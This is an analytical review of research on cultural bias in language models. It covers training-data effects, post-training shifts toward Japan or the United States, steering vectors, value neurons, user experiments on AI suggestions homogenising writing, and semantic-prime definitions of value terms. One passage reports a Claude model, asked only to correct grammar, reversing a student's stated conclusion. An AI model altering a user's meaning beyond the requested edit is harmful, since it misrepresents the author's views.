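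The definition of an error may also contribute. If people in a country average 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 from GPT-4o counts as an error, but if they average 8, an answer of 5 does not. A country whose people firmly reject something is therefore easier to get wrong. The researchers also left Mandarin out of the results, although it had an unusually high error rate for a language with so many websites.

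The web can't have changed much between the two models, so the fall from 72% to 44% must come from something else OpenAI changed. OpenAI may have added other data for languages with few websites.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models cultural questions in 24 languages and let them choose which country to write about. The models named a wider range of countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (a rank correlation of 0.84). In languages with little text, they mostly named a country where the language is official. They did so in 83% of answers in Assamese, compared with 31% in English. A shortage of text therefore seems to make answers less varied, but not necessarily more American.

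In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of OLMo-7B, which its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes. This measures how often a culture appears in what the model learned from much better than a count of websites does. When the model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures, it produced more memorised items for cultures that appear often in the corpus, and none for some of the rare ones. It also favoured extremely common items whatever culture the prompt named. The evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the corpus and retrained the model. The study did not cover value terms, but if the same pattern holds for success, a model might tell the story of the founder who left college even when the prompt is about a fishing town in Ghana.

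Models can be worse at recognizing names that appear very often in text. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested models on 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things in Arabic and English. When asked to pick out the place name in an Arabic text, Llama 3.3 was right for 96% of Western places and 81% of Arab ones. In English, it was right for at least 98% of both. In Arabic, accuracy dropped for Arab names that occur more than a million times in web text. Many of these names are also ordinary words, such as "Makloube", a rice dish whose name also means "flipped". Value terms probably have the same problem, since many are common words with several senses.

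### Whose text it is

Kazemi and colleagues point out that the people who write most of a country's web pages differ from the rest of its population in age, class and sex. Under censorship, people may also tell an interviewer things they would never post. Much of a model's information about a country may also come from text in another language. GPT-4o did better in Hindi and Swahili than those languages' share of websites would predict. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the wide use of English in India and Kenya. If so, the model may have learned about Indian values largely from Indians who write in English, or from foreigners.

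*DiSCo* (2026) tested which of 12 cultures six models prefer by default. With no information about the user, the models chose the United Kingdom or the United States about 35% of the time, twice what an even choice would give. *DiSCo* attributes this to an imbalance in the training data, citing the agreement among models from different developers. That explanation is plausible, but the agreement could also come from post-training, which developers do in similar ways and sometimes with text from each other's models.

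A more direct test is to train a model on more text from a culture and see whether its values move. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that AceGPT-7B, which had additional training on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab values on a ten-question survey in English. This is some evidence against the idea that more text is enough to change a model's values. However, the model's answers could not be placed on the cultural map under the usual scoring, so the result may mainly show that a small model handled the questionnaire badly.

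Fluency in a language doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will match its speakers' opinions either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* compared models' answers with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models came closer to people's opinions as their command of the languages improved, but language ability and closeness to people's opinions were not consistently linked across the Gemma, OLMo and OpenAI families.

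### What post-training changes

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life "in region/place", and told each of eight models to choose the place. Another model listed the countries mentioned in each answer, and was right for 98% of the 264 answers that the researchers checked. Excluding countries where the prompt's language is official, five of the eight models chose Japan most often. Gemini chose Japan and the United States equally often, and the other two models chose the United States most often and Japan second.

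To find out when this preference appears, the researchers used English questions to compare eight base models, which have had only pre-training, with their post-trained versions. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from an average of 148 to 341, while mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training concentrates answers on both countries.

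The conclusion holds for Japan but is doubtful for the United States. Base models failed to name any place for an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the post-trained models. Mentions of Japan per answered question rose from 0.14 in the base models to 0.26 in the post-trained ones, while mentions of the United States fell from 0.28 to 0.26. The change also varied by developer. After post-training, Alibaba's three Qwen models all mentioned the United States less and China much more.

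The OLMo models can be compared in more detail because Ai2 also publishes versions from the middle of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good answers, and later stages use preferences or other rewards. The table shows how often each version mentioned Japan and the United States.

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: fine-tuned | Japan: final | US: base | US: fine-tuned | US: final |
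|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

Most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning. This stage shifted OLMo-2-7B towards the United States and both OLMo 3 models towards Japan, which suggests that the particular training examples matter, although the researchers did not examine them. Comparing a model before and after one stage of training is close to an experiment. The main complication is that the base models needed a different prompt, with sample answers about two other countries. When three of the final OLMo models were given the same prompt, they still favoured much the same countries, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

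The study bears only indirectly on value terms because it counts the countries that models name, not how they describe them. A model that names Japan in answer to a question about family life could describe Japanese families well or in clichés. The prompt also requires the model to choose a country, whereas someone who asks "What is success?" does not. Models may even name Japan because English text so often treats it as an example of a distinctive culture, in which case they could name it constantly and still give an American answer about success by default. The study does show that fine-tuning can greatly change which part of a model's cultural knowledge appears first in its answers.

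Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, also trace a bias to post-training. They gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The post-trained version also preferred an invented country called Zhaodong to one called Bretherland, so it wasn't simply recalling facts about China.

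In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction the developer's nationality would suggest, but with so few pairs that could be chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. For these reasons, and because post-training also uses data, their title is too strong.

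#### Changing the examples

The clearest causal evidence comes from researchers who did the post-training themselves. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (instructions and answers written by a model). They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was in favor, opposed or neutral.

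Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. Both versions started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.

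Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. With two standard datasets, they report little further change, because the better and worse answers mostly differed in style and expressed similar values. That description understates some results, since one method raised support for climate action by 0.27. When the researchers wrote pairs that differed sharply in values, the outcome depended on the method. One method strongly amplified the preferred view if the model already leaned that way, and another hardly changed the model's views.

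These experiments test which views a model endorses, but a model can become more favourable to immigration without changing what it means by freedom or justice. None of them tests the effect of pre-training either. A study could do so by pre-training two models on corpora that differ only in, say, their share of Hindi text, giving both the same post-training, and asking them about success.

### Knowledge that the prompt language does not bring out

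A model may know a good deal about a culture and still not use it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". The researchers call the difference in performance between the two situations the explicit–implicit localization gap:

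$$\text{gap}=P(\text{local answer}\mid\text{English question, country named})-P(\text{local answer}\mid\text{translated question, no country})$$

Researchers tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. A typical question asked whether George or Sergey was a common name "here", and an explicit version began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia." The gap in performance between the two versions was usually more than ten percentage points and tended to be smaller in larger models. It was 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter one. This comparison changes both the language and the context, so some of the gap may reflect weak Bengali or Turkish. But adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap, so the models must already have had the local knowledge.

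As with Gemini's metaphors, naming the country made short stories more alike, and a language model that compared them judged them more stereotypical.

Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the answer becomes local. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the embedding of every token. The researchers ran the Russian question through Gemma 2, saved the last token's embedding after a given layer, and substituted it for the corresponding embedding while the model processed the English question. The English options were numbered 1 and 2, and the Russian ones were lettered A and B. An answer of "2", for Sergey, meant that the patch had carried over something about Russia, while "B" meant that it had carried over only the finished answer. Local answers in the English numbering were most common when the researchers patched layers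 in the middle of the model, roughly 23 to 30. Naming the country had a stronger effect than changing the language, but in the same layers.

#### How a steering vector works

The researchers then tried to produce local answers without naming the country. They collected the embeddings *h* at one layer for many prompts that mention the country and for the same prompts without it. The steering vector *v* is the difference between the two averages, and the model's embeddings are shifted by a multiple *α* of it as it writes:

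$$v=\bar h_{\text{country named}}-\bar h_{\text{no country}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, suppose the prompts that mention Turkey average (4, 2) and the others average (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, 1). The subtraction cancels everything the prompts have in common and leaves mostly what the mention of Turkey added. With *α* = 2, adding twice this vector to an embedding of (1, 0) gives (5, 2). Unlike CultureSteer, this method involves no further training.

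The table shows the share of local answers from the smaller of two Gemma 2 models. The vector comes from translated prompts.

| Task | No country named | With steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Cultural questions written by a model | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CulturalBench, an existing set of cultural questions | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

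Steering closed about two-thirds of the gap for cities but only about a sixth for CulturalBench. It worked best on simple facts and worst on broader questions about culture, which are closer to value terms. A vector computed from names alone also raised the scores on the other three tasks, so it contained more than a list of names. Even the average of the vectors for other cultures raised the share of local answers for Turkey from 0.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the vector from Turkish prompts. This suggests the model has a general way of adapting an answer to the place a language comes from, which prompts in that language only partly activate.

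Steered stories were nearly as varied as stories from prompts that named no country, and the judging model rated them less stereotypical than stories from prompts that named one. The researchers did not ask readers from the five cultures, who might disagree.

Changing the embeddings changed the answers, so the effect of steering is causal in that sense. But this doesn't show whether pre-training or post-training made the American answer the default, because the same vector could work in either case.

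### Neurons linked to values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, applied similar methods to Schwartz's ten basic values. They compared intrinsic values, which a model expresses without being told to, with prompted values, which it expresses because a prompt says, for example, "You value Stimulation." They computed an intrinsic and a prompted vector for each value. To do this, they had a language model sort responses to real users' questions by whether they expressed the value, then subtracted the average embedding of the responses that did not from the average of those that did.

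The two vectors partly overlap. To test what is separate, Han and colleagues removed from each the part that points in the direction of the other:

$$v_{\text{intrinsic only}}=v_{\text{intrinsic}}-\frac{v_{\text{intrinsic}}\cdot v_{\text{prompted}}}{v_{\text{prompted}}\cdot v_{\text{prompted}}}\,v_{\text{prompted}}$$

Adding the full intrinsic vector to a Qwen model raised its questionnaire score for the value by an average of 1.74 on a six-point scale. The part left after the subtraction raised it by only 0.47. The full prompted vector raised the score by 2.21, and the part left after the corresponding subtraction raised it by 1.62. So a prompt seems to activate much of what the model would use unprompted, and a good deal more.

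Some of what prompting adds has little to do with any particular value. The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors point in similar directions for all ten values, and Han and colleagues interpret this common part as a tendency to follow instructions. That may help explain why cultural prompting produces caricatures, since the model may be following the instruction to be Japanese as well as using what it learned about Japan in training. This is a conjecture, because Han and colleagues tested values and not nationalities.

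The researchers also looked for individual neurons that contribute to the vectors. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that responds to some pattern in the text and adds a fixed direction to the embedding. They sorted neurons by whether that direction was close to what the two vectors share or to what distinguishes them. Turning up either kind made the model express the value more, and the shared neurons often had the larger effect. This evidence again comes from an intervention, but the descriptions of what each neuron responds to come from an automated method and are less certain.

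Vectors from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors capture a value's meaning independently of language. The result is equally consistent with the model using an English-centred idea of achievement in every language. The vectors changed the model's self-ratings much more than its free text, where the effect was 0.98 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

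The neurons for achievement hint at the kinds of stories from which a model learns the word. While neurons specific to prompted values tend to respond to definitions and keywords, those specific to intrinsic achievement respond to personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even where the word does not appear. These are familiar parts of stories in which a person sets a goal and reaches it. The researchers did not test whether the same neurons respond to stories in which success belongs to a whole family.

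## What happens to people who use the models

Researchers wrote almost all the prompts in the tests described so far. A person who wants help with a job application or a wedding speech writes her own prompt, and she can ignore, edit or argue with the answer. How much a model's bias affects her depends on the answers she gets in ordinary use and how much of them she keeps.

### Claude in twenty languages

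Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, is based on a sample of 309,815 real conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally across three models and the 20 most common languages on Anthropic's website. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, the responses in each conversation expressed. The researchers grouped values that tend to appear together into four axes, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

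| Axis | Languages at one end | Languages at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigour: English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

Claude's answers differed most between languages in warmth and candour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude joked and praised users' ideas more, while in English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic suggests, for example, that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who asked Claude for feedback on the same business plan could form different views of how good it is.

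That example is the closest the study comes to addressing success, and it concerns tone. Claude could apply the same idea of a successful business in both languages and give its verdict more gently in one. The news site The Decoder points out that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and that the company could not fully rule out language bias in the labelling. If the labelling model labels ordinary Arabic courtesy as warmth, Arabic answers will be rated warm regardless of the advice they contain.

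Anthropic did not measure how the differences affect users, and it does not know what causes them or how many of them users would want. In *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, a report in The Week, Tran (2026) suggests switching languages to get a friendlier tone, but it isn't clear that anyone would notice the change.

### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured effects on users. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had all lived in their country since birth. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The topics correspond to symbols,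 heroes, rituals and values, which Hofstede treated as the layers of a culture. GPT-4o offered suggestions of up to ten words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, whenever they paused, and they could press tab to accept one.

The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure suggested was almost always Western, and was never the person an Indian participant ended up writing about.

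The researchers measured similarity by turning each text into an embedding and comparing every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Their significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the 6,960 pairs as independent, although they come from only 118 people. Texts also became more alike within each country.

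Cosine similarity can't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. AI suggestions moved Indian texts further towards unassisted American texts (an effect size of 0.22) than they moved American texts towards unassisted Indian ones (0.12). Both effects are small, so the evidence that the two groups converged is stronger than the evidence that they converged on an American style.

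Suggestions also made it harder for a simple program to guess each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone. Guessing "Indian" for every assisted email would have been right 55% of the time, so the program could hardly tell which country those emails came from. The emails didn't mention dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country, which suggests that the style had changed as well as the subject matter.

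#### What changed in the Indian texts

One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family, bursting crackers and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about "lights and sweets", family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth", though this text also mentioned lamps and fireworks. Unassisted descriptions of biryani mentioned regional styles and side dishes, while assisted ones more often praised rich flavours. Much of the detail missing from the assisted texts is the kind that conveys a cultural narrative.

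The numbers are too small to show that people changed their choices. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without them did. Christmas was about equally common in both groups. Indian public figures appeared in 54% of unassisted texts and 44% of assisted ones. The question about public figures is the closest to value terms, because people tend to choose someone they think has lived admirably. However, the participants named so many different people that the researchers could not compare the descriptions.

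#### Who saved more time

With AI suggestions, Indians took 35% less time on average to write each text (180 seconds, down from 278), and Americans took 30% less (161 seconds, down from 232). These reductions did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans gained more, because they wrote faster relative to the number of suggestions they accepted.

That measure is misleading because it divides a person's total writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, so it includes the speed she would have had without help. If two people each write 30 words a minute, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts five, their scores are 15 and 6, even if the suggestions saved neither any time. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower anyway. The experiment gives no good evidence that either group saved more time.

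### Complete drafts

No one appears to have repeated this experiment exactly. The closest follow-up is *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two they could call up an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect for the other. The indirect drafts had more apologies and softened requests. The table shows how the number of such indirect expressions per 100 words changed between each person's unaided email and their assisted ones.

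| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. But participants kept so much of the drafts that this result is close to arithmetic. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If *r* is that share, *d* is the draft's score and *b* is the writer's usual score, then roughly

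$$\text{change}\approx r\,(d-b)$$

Suppose an email draft scores 7 and two writers each keep 90% of it. A writer who normally scores 2 moves by 4.5 points, and one who normally scores 6.5 moves by 0.45. They send nearly the same email, and the first writer moves more because they started further from the draft, not because they were more easily influenced.

The experiment therefore shows that people will send a draft in a style that isn't theirs, even to an imagined boss. It doesn't show that their own style changed, because nobody wrote another email without help afterwards. It also doesn't show that Japanese workers normally receive direct drafts, because the researchers chose the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast, and all three models they used wrote much more indirectly when prompted in Japanese. The results for Americans show that the influence doesn't have to be Western.

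### An essay on money and happiness

None of these texts was about success, leadership or a good life. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used a more closely related essay question, "Does money lead to happiness?" Of 100 native English speakers in the United States, 45 wrote alone and 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the others had it write much of the essay.

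Heavy users of language models were 69% more likely than people who wrote alone to take neither side in an essay about money and happiness. Their essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied less on personal experience. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, which would also produce more neutral essays. All the participants lived in one country, so the study can't show whether the essays moved towards one culture's idea of a good life. The most useful next step would be an experiment that gives Indian and American writers the same question, with and without a model's help.

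### Whether users notice a mismatch

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a collection of value judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In a separate analysis of a user questionnaire from the same countries, more than 80% of respondents considered it at least "somewhat necessary" for language models to fit their culture. Respondents' reasons for not using models on value-laden matters included a mismatch with their culture or values, unreliability, and the models' lack of personal context. Most also said that a better cultural fit would make them more willing to use models for such matters.

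This is weak evidence of harm. "Somewhat necessary" is easy to agree with, and few people would say a model should ignore their culture. The questions appear alongside those used to screen applicants for the project, so the respondents may largely be people who had volunteered for paid work on cultural values. The researchers pooled the four countries, which could hide large differences between countries such as Japan and Singapore. Respondents also predicted their own future behaviour and did not point to specific answers that had misled or offended them. Mismatches that users notice may also do less damage than those they miss.

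In the same paper, Yao and colleagues reanalysed conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations between models and people born in 75 countries. When users explained why they preferred an answer, 11.4% of their comments mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even when the two answers differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of comments mentioned values. People may respond to values without saying so, but these figures suggest that users can prefer a helpful answer even if it assumes an idea of a good life that they don't share.

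### From a biased default to a narrower public language

The concern that connects these studies is homogenisation, the fear that people in different cultures will come to write, and perhaps think, more alike. The argument has three steps:

1. Models favour the outlook of some cultures by default.
2. People from other cultures take over the models' wording and examples.
3. Public language becomes narrower as more of it resembles the default.

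Agarwal and colleagues add that future models will train on this text, which would strengthen the original bias.

A good deal of evidence suggests that models have a biased default, though it varies by model and subject, and Gemini's metaphors for success showed no lean towards the United States. The experiments show that people adopt what a model offers, at least in short texts written for researchers, but they don't show that people adopt its ideas about value terms. In the test with insurance slogans, for example, no customer or advertiser had to choose between the slogans.

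The evidence that public language has narrowed is weaker. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts written since language models came into use carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. When the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts, the traces weakened by more than this change over time. They describe the effect of rewriting as an upper bound, since real authors use models selectively. Better translation software could explain some of the change over time. A Korean chemist whose English has lost these traces may also still have the same idea of a successful career.

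The term "narrower" also needs some care. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the texts were less varied as a group when participants had suggestions, but Indian participants used a more varied vocabulary within each text, reaching the American level.

#### Resisting, editing and sharing words

A low acceptance rate is poor evidence that users resist a model's influence. In the same experiment, participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but suggestions appeared at almost every pause, so GPT-4o still supplied 53% of the average Indian participant's text and 42% of the average American participant's.

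Refusing to let the model write is a more effective way to avoid its influence. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, only 64% of the American employees called up both email drafts, compared with 97% of the Japanese. One who declined explained that writing from her own feelings was "more genuine". The researchers left people who didn't call up both drafts out of their main results, so the average effect on everyone who is offered a draft would be smaller than reported. Abdulhai and colleagues found that light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote without a model.

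Even when people write their own draft and ask a model only for corrections, it can change their meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Abdulhai and colleagues asked a Claude model to correct only the grammar, and it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A careful author would catch that reversal, but might miss the loss of an anecdote or a local expression.

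A shared vocabulary can also be useful. An engineer in Osaka who writes to a client in Chicago may reasonably want a direct email, which the client may understand better. None of these experiments measured how well readers understood the texts, so they did not test this benefit. With value terms, shared wording could also hide a disagreement. Two business partners might both write that success means "lasting growth" and discover only later that one meant profits and the other meant a firm her children could inherit. Researchers could test for this by asking readers to explain what the writer would count as success, then asking the writer whether the readers were right.

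## Separating a concept's content from its cultural story

If two business partners both write that success means "lasting growth", we have to restate what each of them means to know whether they agree. But a restatement that uses "prosperity" or "achievement" has the same problem, because these are value terms too, and they will carry English assumptions into any translation. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard suggest defining words using only a few dozen very simple meanings that, they argue, every language can express.

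### Defining a word in 65 simple meanings

Wierzbicka and Goddard call their system the natural semantic metalanguage (NSM). Its simplest meanings are semantic primes, which nobody can paraphrase in simpler terms. The primes include "someone", "people", "want", "know", "do", "happen", "good", "bad", "because" and "not". Boas (2025), in *Semantic frames as an empirical metalanguage for linguistic analysis*, describes how Wierzbicka published a first list in 1972 and then tested it on languages including Russian, Japanese, Ewe and Warlpiri. She and her colleagues added some meanings and dropped others that failed in some languages, and the list now has about 65.

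An explication is a paraphrase of a word in these simple meanings. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) explains how linguists write one. They collect sentences that use the word in a single sense, draft a paraphrase, and substitute it for the word to see whether the sentences still mean the same. They also remove unnecessary lines. An explication may contain a few slightly more complex words, called semantic molecules, if these are simpler than the word it explains. Writing one explication can take an expert weeks or months.

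The following explication of "X succeeded" is only an illustration and does not come from a linguist:

1. Someone wanted something to happen.
2. Because of this, X did some things.
3. After this, it happened because X did these things.
4. People can think about it like this: "this is something good."

Stories about success add more lines. The story of a founder who left college might add "X did these things not because other people wanted it" and "after this, X had many things". The story of a daughter who does well in an exam might add "because of this, X's mother and father can live well", with "mother" and "father" as molecules. English speakers say that both people "succeeded", so the word's meaning in English doesn't have to include either addition.

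NSM Approach's *NSM in a nutshell* distinguishes explications, which describe the meanings of words, from cultural scripts, which describe values and attitudes. The founder's story belongs in a cultural script, which might begin "many people here think like this: it is good if someone does things not because other people want it". Someone can know this script and reject it without misunderstanding the word "success".

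The four lines look neutral only because the first was revised. The obvious version, "X wanted something to happen", excludes a daughter who sat the exam only because her family wanted her to. Even the revised line excludes a success that nobody had hoped for. Removing the line would include that case, but the remaining lines would require only that X did something and something good happened because of it, which is equally true of a kind deed. A core that is thin enough for everyone to accept may no longer distinguish success from other things, much as Rawls's concept of justice leaves the important questions to rival conceptions.

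Value terms may not be universal even if the primes are. The universality claim in NSM is about meanings like "want" and "good", while an explication of "success" describes one English word. To compare "success" with the Akan word from the Ghanaian interviews, a linguist has to write an explication of each and see which lines match. That would help to show whether material comfort is part of the Akan word's meaning, but few lines may match.

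### Objections to universal primes

Boas doubts that anyone can yet call the primes universal, because linguists have tested them on only a small share of the world's languages. Baartmans and colleagues put the number tested at more than 90, out of several thousand. NSM's supporters give different accounts of how many languages have words for the primes. NSM Approach says "most (possibly all)", while Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)* says "all languages".

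The best-known counterexample is Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. The linguist Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that it has approximate quantity words but none for "one", "two" or "many". Other linguists dispute his analysis. Boas also cites Stephen Levinson's suggestion that some languages may lack clear counterparts to "think" and "feel". That would be a more serious problem here, because it is hard to explain wisdom or freedom without "think", "feel" or "want".

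Goddard responds to cases like these by saying that a prime has to match only one sense of a word. The English "want" can also mean "lack", as in "for want of a nail", but that sense is not the prime. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, since a linguist can often find some sense of some word that fits. The dispute matters less when comparing two particular languages, because English and Hindi speakers can compare ideas of success using any simple meanings their languages share, whether or not Pirahã has them too.

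A more practical objection is that explications depend on the intuitions of whoever writes them. Boas discusses a published explication of "jog" that includes the line "X does this because X wants to be healthy". He points out that a man who jogs over to some picnic tables to search under them isn't doing it for his health. The line comes from a familiar story about joggers and isn't part of the word's meaning. Boas adds that people's ideas of what is healthy differ and change over time, so the explication of a simple verb includes a value term. But the mistake was easy to find, because it took only one ordinary sentence in which "jog" fits and the line is false. The same test works for "success".

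Boas prefers an approach from the linguist Charles Fillmore, who held that people understand a word only against a background of experience, beliefs and practices, called a frame. "We never open our presents until morning" makes many readers think of Christmas, although none of its words is specific to Christmas. FrameNet, a database built on this idea, describes about 1,200 frames and the roles in each, with more than 200,000 annotated examples from real texts. A frame for success would presumably have roles for the person, the aim and whoever judges the result. Two cultures could share these roles but fill them differently, for example with the market as the judge in one and the grandparents in the other. Shared roles are a looser kind of common content than an explication, but researchers can check them against texts more easily.

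### Explications written by language models

Since explications take experts so long, Baartmans and colleagues trained two small Llama models, which they call DeepNSM, to write them. The training set has about 44,000 explications by Gemini 2.0 Flash, selected from more than 440,000 by automatic scoring. One part of the score, legality, measures how closely an explication keeps to the primes:

$$\text{legality}=\frac{10\,(\text{primes}-\text{molecules})}{\text{total words}}$$

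The other part, substitutability, measures whether the explication conveys the right word. The researchers hide the word *w* in a passage *x* and ask a language model to guess it, first without the explication *e* and then with it:

$$\Delta=\log p(w\mid x,e)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

If the explication raises the probability of "success" from 0.01 to 0.20, Δ is log 20, or about 3. Two further terms reward explications that contain no unnecessary lines and still work with less of the passage. The researchers also translated each text into five languages for which machine translation is poor, and back into English. The last column of the table shows how much of the wording remained after translation into Kinyarwanda and back, on a scale from 0 to 100.

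| Text | Share of primes | Legality | Substitutability | Survival in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definitions | 8% | −4.7 | 12.1 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 2.3 | 7.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 4.6 | 7.0 | 51.3 |
| DeepNSM 8B | 64% | 5.4 | 7.3 | 55.6 |

Explications survive translation much better than dictionary definitions, but they are worse at conveying which word is meant. Dictionary definitions averaged 12.1 on this, compared with 7.3 for DeepNSM's explications. Baartmans and colleagues call the dictionary's lead misleading, because definitions use few primes and often repeat the word they define. But repetition can't explain the whole lead, because only 10% of the definitions were circular. Even if all of those received the highest possible score of 40, the rest would average (12.1 − 4) / 0.9, or 9.0, which is still higher than DeepNSM's average.

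The dictionary's lead may come partly from association. A definition of "success" that contains "achievement" makes a model more likely to guess "success", whether or not it explains what success is. The translation result may simply reflect that short, common words are easier to translate, rather than that primes are universal. Only 29% of the words in the smallest Llama model's explications were primes, yet those explications still scored 45.0 in Kinyarwanda. A comparison with definitions in plain everyday English would help distinguish the two explanations.

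In a blind ranking, people put a DeepNSM explication first 46% of the time and GPT-4o's 28% of the time. The ranking shows which explication they found best, but not whether it was right. Baartmans and colleagues warn people to check the explications before relying on them.

For value terms, the source of the training data is a bigger problem. Gemini wrote the training explications from English example sentences, for senses listed in an English dictionary. DeepNSM could therefore write "X did these things not because other people wanted it" as part of the meaning of success. Using only simple words keeps out biased vocabulary, but it wouldn't exclude this line, because every word in it is a prime.

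### The same proverb in different languages

Proverbs are a convenient way to test whether a concept's content can be separated from its cultural story, because many different stories can illustrate the same lesson. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,970 short stories that four small models from 2024 wrote based on 414 proverbs in 15 languages. Each comparison pairs a story written from the original English or Arabic proverb with one that the same model wrote from a translation or an equivalent proverb. About 93% of the originals were English.

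The researchers measured how far the two stories in each pair differ by the cosine distance between their embeddings. They also measured how powerful each character or other entity *e* in a story seems, by comparing its embedding with two sets of words:

$$S(e)=v(e)\cdot\frac{v(\text{dominant})+v(\text{leader})+v(\text{control})}{3}-v(e)\cdot\frac{v(\text{weak})+v(\text{victim})+v(\text{oppressed})}{3}$$

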